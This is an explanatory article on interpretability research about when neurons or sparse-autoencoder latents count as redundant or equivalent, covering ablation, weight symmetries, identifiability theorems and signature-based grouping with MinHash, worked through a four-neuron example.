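# Redundancy and equivalence among neurons in neural network interpretability

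## Neurons, features and how their behaviour is recorded

Neural network interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network between its input and its output. Researchers often begin by running the network on a collection of inputs and recording what each internal component does on each one. The records often show components that behave identically, or so similarly that studying both seems unnecessary. Researchers group these components, keep one from each group to represent the rest, and sometimes delete the others. But a record covers finitely many inputs and a network accepts any number of them, so two components can agree on every input tried so far and differ on the next. When does agreement on finitely many inputs justify treating two components as the same?

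### Neurons and their weights

A network passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by an incoming weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The simplest nonlinear function in wide use is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For a neuron with incoming weights w and bias β, the activation on input x is

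h(x) = ReLU(w·x + β).

The next layer receives a neuron's activation h(x) multiplied by its outgoing weights, which are a fixed list of numbers, plus the contributions of all the other neurons in the same layer as the neuron. The outgoing weights therefore determine how the neuron's activity affects the rest of the network, while the incoming weights determine when the neuron is active and how strongly.

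Four small neurons will serve as a running example. A single number x feeds all of them:

- a = ReLU(x)
- b = ReLU(2x)
- c = ReLU(x − 1)
- d = ReLU(−x)

Neurons a and b are active whenever x is positive, c is active only when x exceeds 1, and d is active only when x is negative.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the neurons are in multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which alternate with attention blocks. Each block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to that stream, so only the amount added varies with the input.

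Many recent models use gated neurons instead of plain ReLU neurons, which are clearly either on or off. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies gated neurons. Each one has two sets of incoming weights and so computes two sums. The network passes one sum through a smooth function similar to ReLU and multiplies the result by the other sum. The product can be negative and is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold for counting the neuron as active.

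### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers also record activations from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are additional networks trained on the activations of the model they want to understand. An SAE takes a vector r of activations from one place in the model and computes f = g(W(r − p) + q), where W is a matrix of learned weights, p and q are learned constants and g is traditionally ReLU. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, also known as a feature. The SAE then approximates r as a sum of fixed vectors, one decoder direction per latent, each multiplied by that latent's activation. Training favours an accurate reconstruction with most latents at zero on any given input, and there are usually many more latents than entries in r. Like a neuron, a latent has one activation per input and one fixed direction. Below, "unit" means either a neuron or a latent.

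### The table of units and inputs

Every grouping method starts from a table that records each unit's activation on each input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives each input a row and each neuron a column. Other researchers swap the rows and columns, which doesn't change the information in the table. A neuron's entries form its activation vector, which *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019) defines as the list of the neuron's outputs on all the inputs. In a language model, an input is usually one token (a word or a piece of one) at its position in a text, because the same word produces different activations in different contexts.

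A coarser version of the table contains only ones and zeros. In *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, Kutomanov (2026) records a one when the weighted sum going into a neuron's ReLU is positive and a zero otherwise, which gives each neuron an on/off signature. Even this table has about four billion cells at the sizes Kutomanov works with, a layer of 2,048 neurons and a sample of about two million inputs.

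The order of the neurons in the table carries no information, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, does not change what the network computes. Klabunde and colleagues note that most similarity measures ignore the order for this reason. Whether two neurons are the same therefore has to be judged by what they do.

For the running example, take the sample −2, −1, 2, 3.

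| Neuron | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | On/off signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = ReLU(x) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0011 |
| b = ReLU(2x) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0011 |
| c = ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0011 |
| d = ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1100 |

Neurons a, b and c switch on for the same inputs, but with different activations. Neuron b's activation is twice a's in every column, and would be for any other x, because ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x). Neuron c's activation is half of a's at x = 2 but two thirds of a's at x = 3, so c is not a constant multiple of a.

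The signatures of a and c match only because the sample contains no input greater than 0 and at most 1. At x = 0.5, neuron a has activation 0.5, b has activation 1, and c is off, so adding a column for this input would distinguish c from the other two. The signatures alone don't show that a and b would match on any sample, while a and c would not. Here we can tell from the formulas, which are easy to read for four neurons with one input each but much harder to use in a real network.

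### Why it matters whether two units are the same

Explaining a network piece by piece requires knowing how many pieces it has, which depends on when two neurons count as the same. The running example has four distinct neurons if only neurons with identical activations count as the same, three if neurons whose activations differ by a constant positive factor also do, and two if neurons only need matching on/off signatures. There are other senses of "same" as well. The choice matters in practice for models the size of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open language model with 458,752 MLP neurons.

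Researchers commonly have a language model write a short description of each unit, and many of the descriptions are alike. Labels written by human experts also repeat. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE features from two language models and found that experts had used only 235 different labels for them. The most common label, "plural nouns", was given to 101 features, which may or may not be copies of one feature.

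The "plural nouns" features were not copies of one another. They sat at 18 different sites in the two models, and the experts noted that some were active mainly in scientific contexts and others across several languages. The labels were too coarse to tell the features apart. By McCann's calculation, knowing a feature's label still leaves, on average, the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates. The usual quality check, which tests whether a description predicts when a unit is active, does not expose this problem. McCann points out that two features with the same label and the same on/off pattern on the test texts must get the same score. A shared description is therefore weak evidence that two features are the same, and a high score does not strengthen that evidence.

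Redundancy among units matters most for ablation, the standard way to find out what a unit contributes. Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with a fixed value, either zero (zero ablation) or the unit's average over a dataset (mean ablation), and observing how the output changes. If other units duplicate the ablated one, a small change in output is weak evidence that the unit does little.

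Suppose a later neuron in the running example combines a and b into the output y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which rises with a + b until it reaches 1 and then stays there. On the sample, y is 0 for the two negative inputs and 1 for the two positive ones. Setting either a or b to zero leaves y unchanged on all four inputs, because the other is large enough on its own. Setting both to zero lowers y from 1 to 0 at x = 2 and x = 3. Someone who ablated only one neuron at a time would therefore conclude that both were useless, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

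The example also shows that the replacement value matters. The average of a over the sample is 1.25, and replacing a with this average changes y from 0 to 1 at x = −2 and x = −1, where zero ablation had no effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and the dataset average as different doses of one intervention, and cites earlier work in which the choice of replacement value changed which components an experiment identified. A report that ablating a unit "had no effect" is therefore incomplete unless it states the replacement value.

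Real models behave similarly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-studied mechanism in the small language model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads (components of the attention blocks) help produce that name. The model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. Ablating all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well caused 1.9 times the summed damage from ablating each head individually.

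These are attention heads, and a backup head that does little until another fails can have quite different activations from the head it replaces. Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup and a wholly irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same influence on the output under small changes, and the same (zero) effect under single ablation. The difference appears only after the primary components are removed. Two units can therefore match perfectly in the table and under single ablation, yet still have different functions.

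### The return to single neurons in 2026

For several years, most interpretability researchers would have asked these questions about SAE latents first. They had largely given up on single neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that the neuron is the wrong unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads the concepts over overlapping sets of neurons. SAEs were meant to recover the individual concepts from these overlapping sets.

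Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged that view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked in Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of units that carry a particular behaviour, in this case choosing a verb that agrees with its subject in number. When they kept about 200 neurons and mean-ablated the rest, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller. Neurons had performed worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the summed output of the MLP block. Circuits built from the activations of individual neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from that output.

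In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. Cammarata's view is that neurons grow by branching from what they already detect to related things. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation, and Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The essay describes the audits behind this figure as preliminary, and the figure changes depending on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

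*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks, and the model's prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%.

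That last figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. With the rise in loss held at 2.9%, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the count rose from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000. This is consistent with the claim that a typical neuron has one main job, but it means that reading a large model neuron by neuron involves a very large number of neurons, which is a good reason to ask which of them do the same thing.

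Arora and colleagues faced the same problem on a much smaller scale. To see how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced a circuit of 257 neurons, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those by hand into six groups with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They write that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the method needs, among other things, principled ways to cluster neurons. They take up the clustering problem in a follow-up paper.

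## Six senses in which two neurons can be the same

To sort neurons into groups, researchers need a rule for when two neurons count as the same. They often don't say which rule they use, but six rules cover most cases. In the table, u(x) and v(x) are the activations of two neurons in the same layer on input x, and S is the sample.

| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| Functionally equivalent | u(x) = v(x) for every possible input x |
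| Functionally equivalent up to a positive factor | v(x) = λ·u(x) for every possible input x, with one fixed number λ > 0 |
| Functionally equivalent on a domain D | u(x) = v(x) for every x in D |
| Equal on the sample | u(x) = v(x) for every x in S |
| Same on/off signature | for every x in S, u is active exactly when v is |
| Equal effect | for every possible input x, setting u to zero changes the network's output exactly as setting v to zero does |

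A domain, such as every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, is usually far larger than any sample. Equal effect is the only relation in the table that involves the outgoing weights and the rest of the network. It is defined using zero ablation, and a different replacement value gives a different relation. The definitions also apply to SAE latents, with the decoder direction in place of the outgoing weights.

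### Which relations imply which

Five implications hold among the relations that compare activations. None of them holds in reverse, and most of the counterexamples come from the running example (a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(2x), c = ReLU(x − 1), d = ReLU(−x)).

| If two neurons are | then they | but the converse fails for |
|---|---|---|
| functionally equivalent | are so up to a positive factor (λ = 1) | a and b, where λ = 2 |
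| functionally equivalent | are so on every domain | a and c on the domain x ≤ 0 |
| functionally equivalent on a domain that contains the sample | are equal on the sample | a and ReLU(2x − 2) on the sample −2, −1, 2: both give 0, 0, 2, but at x = 3 they give 3 and 4 |
| equal on the sample | have the same on/off signature | a and b on the sample −2, −1, 2, 3 |
| functionally equivalent up to a positive factor | have the same on/off signature on any sample | a and c on the sample −2, −1, 2, 3, which differ at x = 0.5 |

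Neurons a and c match trivially for x ≤ 0, since both are off. A less trivial match is possible with two input numbers. For example, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) are different neurons, but they give the same output on any set of inputs where x₁ always equals x₂.

Neither equality on the sample nor equivalence up to a positive factor implies the other. Neurons a and b are equivalent up to a factor but not equal on the sample, and a and ReLU(2x − 2) are equal on three inputs but are not multiples of each other. The last implication in the table also requires "active" to mean "above zero". If a researcher counts a neuron as active only above 0.5, then at x = 0.3 neuron a is inactive, with value 0.3, and b is active, with value 0.6, even though b is twice a.

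For ReLU neurons, activations can be partly recovered from signatures. Kutomanov defines a neuron's activation region as the set of all inputs, sampled or not, on which the neuron is active. For a ReLU neuron, this region is everything on one side of the flat boundary w·x + β = 0. Dividing w and β by the length of w gives the boundary's direction and its signed distance from the origin, which together determine the region. Two neurons with the same region have the same normalised weights and bias, so one is a positive multiple of the other. In the running example, a and b both normalise to weight 1 and bias 0, while c normalises to weight 1 and bias −1.

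So if two ReLU neurons share a signature but are not multiples of each other, some input outside the sample must activate one but not the other. Their activations on the sample may also differ by more than a constant factor, as with a and c. The argument holds if the neurons have non-zero incoming weights and their inputs can take any value. But a neuron deep in a network receives only the values that earlier layers can produce, which may be a much smaller set.

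Equal average activations do not establish any of the six relations. Neuron a has a mean activation of 1.25 on the sample −2, −1, 2, 3, and so does a neuron stuck at 1.25 on every input. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, draw the same distinctions for whole networks, separating weight changes that preserve the output on all inputs from those that preserve it only on a given batch, or only on average over a distribution. Preservation on all inputs implies the other two, but neither of them implies preservation on all inputs. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) studies the batch version and bounds the error when its conditions hold only approximately.

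### Permuting and rescaling neurons

Two operations on the weights, one of which is permutation, explain why functional equivalence, with or without a positive factor, is the natural exact relation for ReLU neurons. All M! orderings of a layer of M neurons compute the same function, as long as each neuron keeps its own weights.

The other is rescaling. Multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some α > 0 and divide its outgoing weights p by α. Because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z), the neuron's contribution to the next layer stays the same:

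(p/α)·ReLU(αz) = p·ReLU(z).

Neuron b with outgoing weight 1 and neuron a with outgoing weight 2 are thus interchangeable. The network's function does not determine the scale of a ReLU neuron, so a difference in scale alone is arbitrary. Kutomanov removes such differences one layer at a time, by normalising every hidden neuron and multiplying the next layer's weights to compensate. The output layer cannot be normalised this way, because no later layer could undo the change.

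Other nonlinear functions allow different changes to the weights. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the sign of all of a tanh neuron's weights leaves the network's output unchanged, but rescaling them does not. In the gated neurons of recent language models, one of the two sums enters the product without passing through a nonlinear function. Multiplying that sum's weights by any non-zero number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number therefore leaves the output unchanged, and if the number is negative, the sign of the neuron's activation flips. For gated neurons, it would thus be reasonable to drop the word "positive" from the relation.

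Lengyel, Highnam and colleagues (2020), in *GENNI*, showed these symmetries in a network of two ReLU neurons with a single input, very close to the running example. They used gradient descent to find other weights that computed the same function, then plotted slices of the weight space around them. The matching weights lay along curves shaped like 1/α, as expected from rescaling. In a three-dimensional slice they formed two intersecting surfaces, which swapping the neurons would produce. The plot also had a hole that neither operation obviously explains. Lengyel and colleagues define "the same function" over all inputs, but their program accepts any weights for which the average squared difference in output over a finite set of inputs is small enough.

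### Identical activations, different effects

Suppose neurons u and v are functionally equivalent up to a factor, v = λu, with outgoing weights p and q. Together they contribute

p·u(x) + q·v(x) = (p + λq)·u(x),

so a single neuron u with outgoing weights p + λq can replace both. If a and b each have outgoing weight 1, then a alone with outgoing weight 3 does the same work. This is exact on every input. (Merging neurons that agree only roughly, or only on the sample, introduces an error that depends on the inputs.)

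Two neurons can be merged even if they affect the output differently. For example, a network might have two outputs, the scores for the words "Austin" and "Dallas", and two copies of a, one with outgoing weights (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). Their activations are identical, so one neuron with outgoing weights (1, 1) can replace both. But ablating the first copy lowers only the score for "Austin", and ablating the second lowers only the score for "Dallas". A single description of when they fire therefore fits both copies, but their effects need separate descriptions.

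Now suppose the two copies of a have outgoing weights +1 and −1 to a single output. Their contributions cancel on every input, so deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the output by x whenever x is positive. The opposite happened when a and b fed a saturating neuron, where each looked useless alone but the pair mattered. Ablating neurons one at a time can therefore overstate or understate the importance of a group.

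More generally, the copies' outgoing weights affect the output only through their sum. Two copies whose weights add up to 3 could have weights of 1 and 2, 3 and 0, or 103 and −100. Ablating one copy measures how the sum is split, which the network's function does not determine.

Equal effect relates less neatly to the other relations. If two ReLU neurons feed the output directly, their effects are p·u(x) and q·v(x). If these effects are equal on every input and not always zero, then p and q point in the same direction and u and v are positive multiples of each other, so the neurons are equivalent up to a positive factor. This does not hold for neurons with no effect. If a and d both have outgoing weights of zero, they have equal effects but nothing else in common.

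With a further nonlinear layer, even the implication for non-zero effects breaks down. Consider the output

y = ReLU(a + c − b/2).

Since b/2 equals a, the network computes y = c. Removing a changes the sum to c − b/2, which is never positive, so y drops to zero. Removing c also drops y to zero, because the remaining sum is a − b/2 = 0. The output needs both neurons, so ablating either one has exactly the same effect on every input. Ablation therefore cannot distinguish a from c, although they are not multiples of each other and switch on at different points.

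### Sussmann's theorem

The question of how far a network's function determines its neurons is older than interpretability. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) ask whether the map from inputs to outputs uniquely specifies a network's architecture, weights and biases. Their question concerns equivalence between networks, not between neurons. In *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026) call two settings of the weights behaviourally equivalent when both yield identical predictions. They list redundant hidden units among the reasons why many settings can be equivalent.

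Héctor Sussmann gave that answer in 1992, in *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map*. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates it for networks with one input and one hidden layer of tanh neurons,

f(x) = k + Σᵢ pᵢ·tanh(wᵢx + βᵢ).

Call such a network reducible if at least one of these conditions holds:

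- some neuron has outgoing weight zero;
- some neuron has incoming weight zero, and so has a constant activation;
- two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias;
- two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

Sussmann proved that a network is reducible exactly when some network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. He also proved that two irreducible networks compute the same function only if reordering neurons and flipping their signs turns one network into the other. The function a minimal tanh network computes therefore determines its neurons, apart from their order and signs.

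The four conditions also cover every kind of redundancy possible in such a network, and Farrugia-Roberts turns them into a procedure for removing it. The procedure deletes neurons with no outgoing weight and folds constant neurons into the output's bias. It merges two identical neurons by adding their outgoing weights, and two opposite neurons by subtracting one outgoing weight from the other. Repeating these steps until none applies, then standardising the neurons' signs and order, reduces all networks that compute the same function to the same network. A cancelling pair disappears in two steps, because merging it leaves a neuron with outgoing weight zero, which is then deleted.

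Later theorems extend Sussmann's result to deeper networks and other nonlinear functions, but they exclude networks with duplicates. Fefferman and Markel's *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1993), for instance, treats tanh networks of several layers and assumes that no two neurons in a layer have biases of the same size. Without such assumptions, the output may depend on two weights only through their sum, as it does with the outgoing weights of duplicates. Farrugia-Roberts points out that the excluded networks have measure zero, so weights drawn at random would almost never contain an exact duplicate. But training does not draw weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts argues that it may favour reducible networks because they are simpler solutions. The theorems do not establish how often training produces exact or near duplicates, which is an empirical question.

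### Summed outgoing weights in ReLU networks

ReLU networks are less well behaved. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) work out when two networks with one hidden layer are symmetry-equivalent. Two networks are equivalent in this sense if a finite series of listed operations turns one into the other without changing the function. The operations include permuting and rescaling neurons, splitting one neuron into duplicates, and adding groups of neurons whose contributions cancel.

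Their criterion uses the identity ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2 to split each neuron's output into a bent part, |z|/2, and a straight part, z/2. A neuron's incoming weights and bias form its incoming vector. Two non-constant neurons belong to the same class if their incoming vectors are multiples of each other, including negative multiples, because |z| = |−z| makes their bent parts the same up to scale. Each class's sum is the total of its neurons' outgoing weight vectors, each multiplied by the length of that neuron's incoming vector. The straight parts of all the neurons, together with any constant neurons, add up to a remainder. Two networks are symmetry-equivalent exactly when every class has the same sum in both (zero if the class is absent) and the remainders are the same.

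In the running example, a, b and d form one class and c forms another. If we leave out c and give a, b and d the outgoing weights pₐ, p_b and p_d, the class sum is pₐ + 2p_b + p_d and the remainder is (pₐ + 2p_b − p_d)·x/2.

| Outgoing weights | Class sum | Remainder | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: 1, b: 1 | 3 | 3x/2 | 3·ReLU(x) |
| a: 3 | 3 | 3x/2 | 3·ReLU(x) |
| a: 2, d: 1 | 3 | x/2 | 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) |

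All three networks have the same class sum, but the third outputs 1 at x = −1, while the others output 0. Matching sums are enough only when the neurons of each class face the same way in both networks and there are no constant neurons to compare.

Theiss and colleagues also construct two networks that compute the same function with no neuron in common. The function is a tent that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. One network computes it as ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). The other uses the mirrored neurons ReLU(−x − 1), ReLU(−x) and ReLU(1 − x) with the same outgoing weights. At x = 3, the first network's neurons have activations 4, 3 and 2, which give 4 − 2·3 + 2 = 0, while the mirrored neurons are all off. Both networks are minimal because the tent has three corners and each neuron can produce only one. Sussmann's conclusion therefore does not carry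 over to ReLU networks, because a minimal ReLU network's function need not determine its neurons, even up to order and scale.

The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports a theorem that two-layer ReLU networks have no symmetries beyond permutation and positive scaling unless two neurons switch at the same boundary. The tent is a counterexample to the theorem as they summarize it, because no two neurons within either tent network share a boundary. The theorem must therefore need some further condition.

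Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their operations account for every pair of networks with the same function. A short argument shows that the operations do so for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and unrestricted inputs. If some class had different sums in two networks, the difference between their outputs would have a crease along that class's boundary, and no other class could remove it. Two networks with the same function must therefore have equal sums for every class, and so equal remainders. The argument fails in deeper networks because neurons in one layer can compensate for neurons in another.

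Theiss and colleagues show that, because cancelling groups can be added freely, two networks with exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between their hidden responses to different inputs. They also prove that, under a feasibility condition, the networks that compute a given function with the smallest total squared weights contain no cancelling groups. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, should therefore discourage cancelling pairs, although the proof covers only the minimum, which training may not reach.

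### The relation each claim needs

Claims about groups of neurons often rest on a weaker relation than they require.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "These neurons fired on the same inputs" | the same on/off signature on the sample |
| "One description of when they fire covers both" | the same on/off behaviour across the whole domain the description is about |
| "One description of when and how strongly they fire covers both" | functional equivalence on that domain, up to a positive factor |
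| "One explanation covers both", including what they do | the same, plus outgoing weights that point in the same direction |
| "Ablating either one has the same result" | equal effect |
| "These neurons are redundant", meaning one can replace both | functional equivalence up to a positive factor on the domain of use, with the outgoing weights merged |
| "This neuron is redundant", meaning one can simply delete it | no effect on the output, whatever the other neurons do |

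Even a perfect duplicate may be redundant in the sense that it can be merged into the other neuron, but not in the sense that it can simply be deleted. With outgoing weights of 1 each, a and b together produce 3·ReLU(x). Merging b into a preserves that output exactly, whereas deleting b and leaving a unchanged reduces it to a third.

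## Grouping neurons by identical on/off patterns

Of the relations that compare activations, a shared on/off signature is the weakest, and it is also the cheapest to check. Kutomanov builds a grouping procedure on it, as a first step towards comparing layers from different networks. The procedure takes one layer of ReLU neurons and a sample of inputs:

1. Normalise the neurons' weights and biases, as described earlier.
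2. Run the sample through the network and record each neuron's on/off signature as a row of ones and zeros.
3. Set aside the neurons whose row is all zeros (never active) or all ones (always active), and count them.
4. Put neurons with identical remaining rows into one equivalence class.
5. Keep the member with the smallest index as the representative, mark the others as equivalent to it on the sample, and record the size of the class.

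The first step has no effect on the groups, because rescaling a neuron by a positive factor leaves its signature unchanged. The smallest-index rule is also harmless here, because every member of a class has the same signature and the later steps use nothing else. (Other rules become relevant when the representative has to replace the other members in the network.)

The class sizes are worth recording because the representatives alone do not determine the original layer. An appendix by Frem, Madero and Wang in Finkel, Fu and Wu's *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) describes a similar reduction for ReLU networks without biases, which drops neurons with zero weights and keeps one neuron per direction. In one example with two inputs and four neurons pointing in three directions, the reduced layer can have two kinds of pattern set, apart from relabelling, but the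 original layer can have three, because it sometimes matters which direction occurs twice. This reduction is exact because neurons that point the same way and have no biases are positive multiples of each other on every input, whereas Kutomanov's classes are based only on the sample.

### Neurons that are never or always active

All never-active neurons have the same signature, so the rule in step 4 would put them in one large class. But their shared signature doesn't show which inputs would activate them. For example, ReLU(x − 5) and ReLU(−x − 5) are both always off on a sample of inputs between −1 and 1, but the first activates only when x > 5 and the second only when x < −5, so no input activates both.

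Neurons that are active on every input in a sample have the same signature even if they compute different functions. For example, on a sample containing the inputs 2 and 3, the neurons a = ReLU(x) and ReLU(10 − x) both have the signature 11, although the first increases with x and the second decreases. A ReLU neuron that is active on the whole sample computes a linear function there, and any linear function that stays positive on the sample has the same signature.

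Kutomanov instead uses the counts of never-active and always-active neurons as diagnostics. If a large share of neurons (above 10 to 40%) are never active, training may have gone wrong or the sample may miss the regions where those neurons respond. If a large share are always active, the sample may have too little variety.

Setting these neurons aside may discard true duplicates. On the sample 2, 3, the procedure discards both a and b, although b is twice a everywhere. The filter also keeps neurons that are active on only one input out of thousands. If two neurons are active only on the same single input, their match is hardly better evidence of duplication than two rows of zeros.

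### Finding the groups without comparing pairs

A program can group neurons with identical on/off patterns without comparing every pair, by computing a hash of each neuron's row and collecting the neurons whose hashes are equal. A hash function turns a row of any length into a short number, and equal rows always get the same number.

With only four inputs, the program can hash each row by reading it as a binary number. On the sample −2, −1, 2, 3, neurons a, b and c have the row 0011, which is 3, and d has the row 1100, which is 12. The program puts a, b and c in one class, represented by a, and d in a class of its own.

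For a layer of 2,048 neurons and two million inputs, Kutomanov estimates that comparing all pairs takes about 8 trillion operations. Hashing reads each of the table's four billion cells once. Two different rows can share a hash by accident, but with well-mixed 64-bit hashes the chance of this happening anywhere in the layer is about one in nine trillion, and comparing the full rows within each class removes that risk. Filling in the table takes much more computation than hashing it, about two trillion multiplications if each neuron receives 512 numbers.

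Adding the input 0.5, which separates c from a and b, breaks up the class of three:

| Neuron | x = −2 | x = −1 | x = 0.5 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = ReLU(x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b = ReLU(2x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c = ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d = ReLU(−x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding inputs can split a class but can never join two neurons whose patterns already differ. No further input will separate neurons that are positive multiples of each other, such as a and b. The procedure therefore finds every true duplicate, apart from the neurons set aside in step 3 and rounding errors at inputs very close to a boundary. Its only other errors are to group neurons that are different. For example, on the original four inputs, the signature 0011 fits any ReLU neuron that switches on at some point from −1 up to (but not including) 2 and stays on beyond it, whatever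 its slope.

### Jaccard distance and MinHash

Exact grouping treats two neurons that differ on one input in two million just like two neurons with nothing in common. To measure near matches, Kutomanov uses the Jaccard index of two signatures,

J = (number of inputs on which both neurons are active) / (number of inputs on which at least one is active),

and defines the Jaccard distance as 1 − J. On the five inputs above, a is active on three and c on two of those three, so J = 2/3 and their distance is 1/3. Neurons a and d are never active together, so their distance is 1.

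The index ignores inputs on which both neurons are off, which is sensible for neurons that are rarely active. Two neurons that are each active on a different 1% of the inputs match on 98% of the sample because both are off, but their Jaccard distance is 1. The measure treats active and inactive states differently, so if each neuron is instead *inactive* on a different 1%, the distance is only 0.02.

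MinHash estimates this distance from a much shorter record. It shuffles the sample inputs into a random order and records, for each neuron, the position of the first input that activates it. Two neurons get the same number exactly when the first input to activate either of them activates both. For a and c, that first input is equally likely to be 0.5, 2 or 3, and the numbers match if it is 2 or 3, so the probability of a match is 2/3. This probability always equals J, a result that Kutomanov credits to a 1997 paper by Andrei Broder. Repeating the procedure with K independent shuffles gives each neuron a list of K numbers, and the fraction of entries that differ between two neurons' lists estimates the distance between them.

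Two different signatures can still produce identical lists, with probability J^K, because all K shuffles have to match. In Kutomanov's example, J = 0.9 and K = 100, so the probability is 0.9^100, or about 0.000027.

MinHash works well in that example only because the two signatures are fairly far apart. If two neurons are active on the same 7,999 inputs and one is also active on one more, then J = 7,999/8,000, and even 512 shuffles fail to separate them about 94% of the time. MinHash is therefore unsuitable for exact grouping, and Kutomanov's procedure rightly groups identical rows first and applies MinHash only to the representatives. Ranking near matches also takes many shuffles. Kutomanov's bound requires 738 shuffles to order two distances correctly with 95% confidence if they differ by 0.1, and 2,951 if they differ by 0.05.

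### The ellipse experiment

Kutomanov tried the method on two small networks, each with two inputs, 32 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. Each learned to classify points in a 20-by-20 square as inside or outside an ellipse. Both reached about 99% accuracy on held-out points, while always answering "outside" would be right about 91% of the time. The sample had 16,000 points spread evenly along both axes, slightly more than the 15,823 that Kutomanov estimated were necessary.

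Kutomanov then estimated the distance between every neuron in the first network and every neuron in the second, using MinHash with 512 shuffles, and paired the neurons one to one to minimize the total distance. The average distance over the 32 pairs, called the layer distance, was 0.1696, compared with 0.1560 using exact Jaccard distances. The MinHash estimates differed from the exact distances by 0.0136 on average over all 1,024 possible pairs.

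The two layer distances do not agree with the published list of matches. The 32 listed distances average about 0.180 for MinHash and 0.183 for the exact calculation. The approximation looks sound, since 28 of the 32 pairs are the same in both lists. The exact distances vary widely, with nine pairs closer than 0.05 and nine further apart than 0.25, including two above 0.8.

Kutomanov interprets the result as a relatively high degree of similarity, but the experiment includes no baseline, such as a pair of untrained networks or networks trained on different tasks. A rough calculation suggests that neurons pointing in random directions might match almost as well. For neurons whose boundaries pass through the middle of the square, a distance of 0.17 corresponds to directions about 17 degrees apart, while 32 directions around a circle are on average about 11 degrees apart.

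More importantly for grouping, Kutomanov compares neurons across two networks and never looks for duplicates within one. Kutomanov reports no group sizes and no counts of never-active or always-active neurons. All 32 neurons of each network enter the matching, although the procedure would admit only one per class. Either the filtering removed nothing or Kutomanov skipped it, but the paper doesn't say which. The experiment therefore tests MinHash as an approximation and provides no evidence about how often trained neurons share a signature, or whether those that do are interchangeable.

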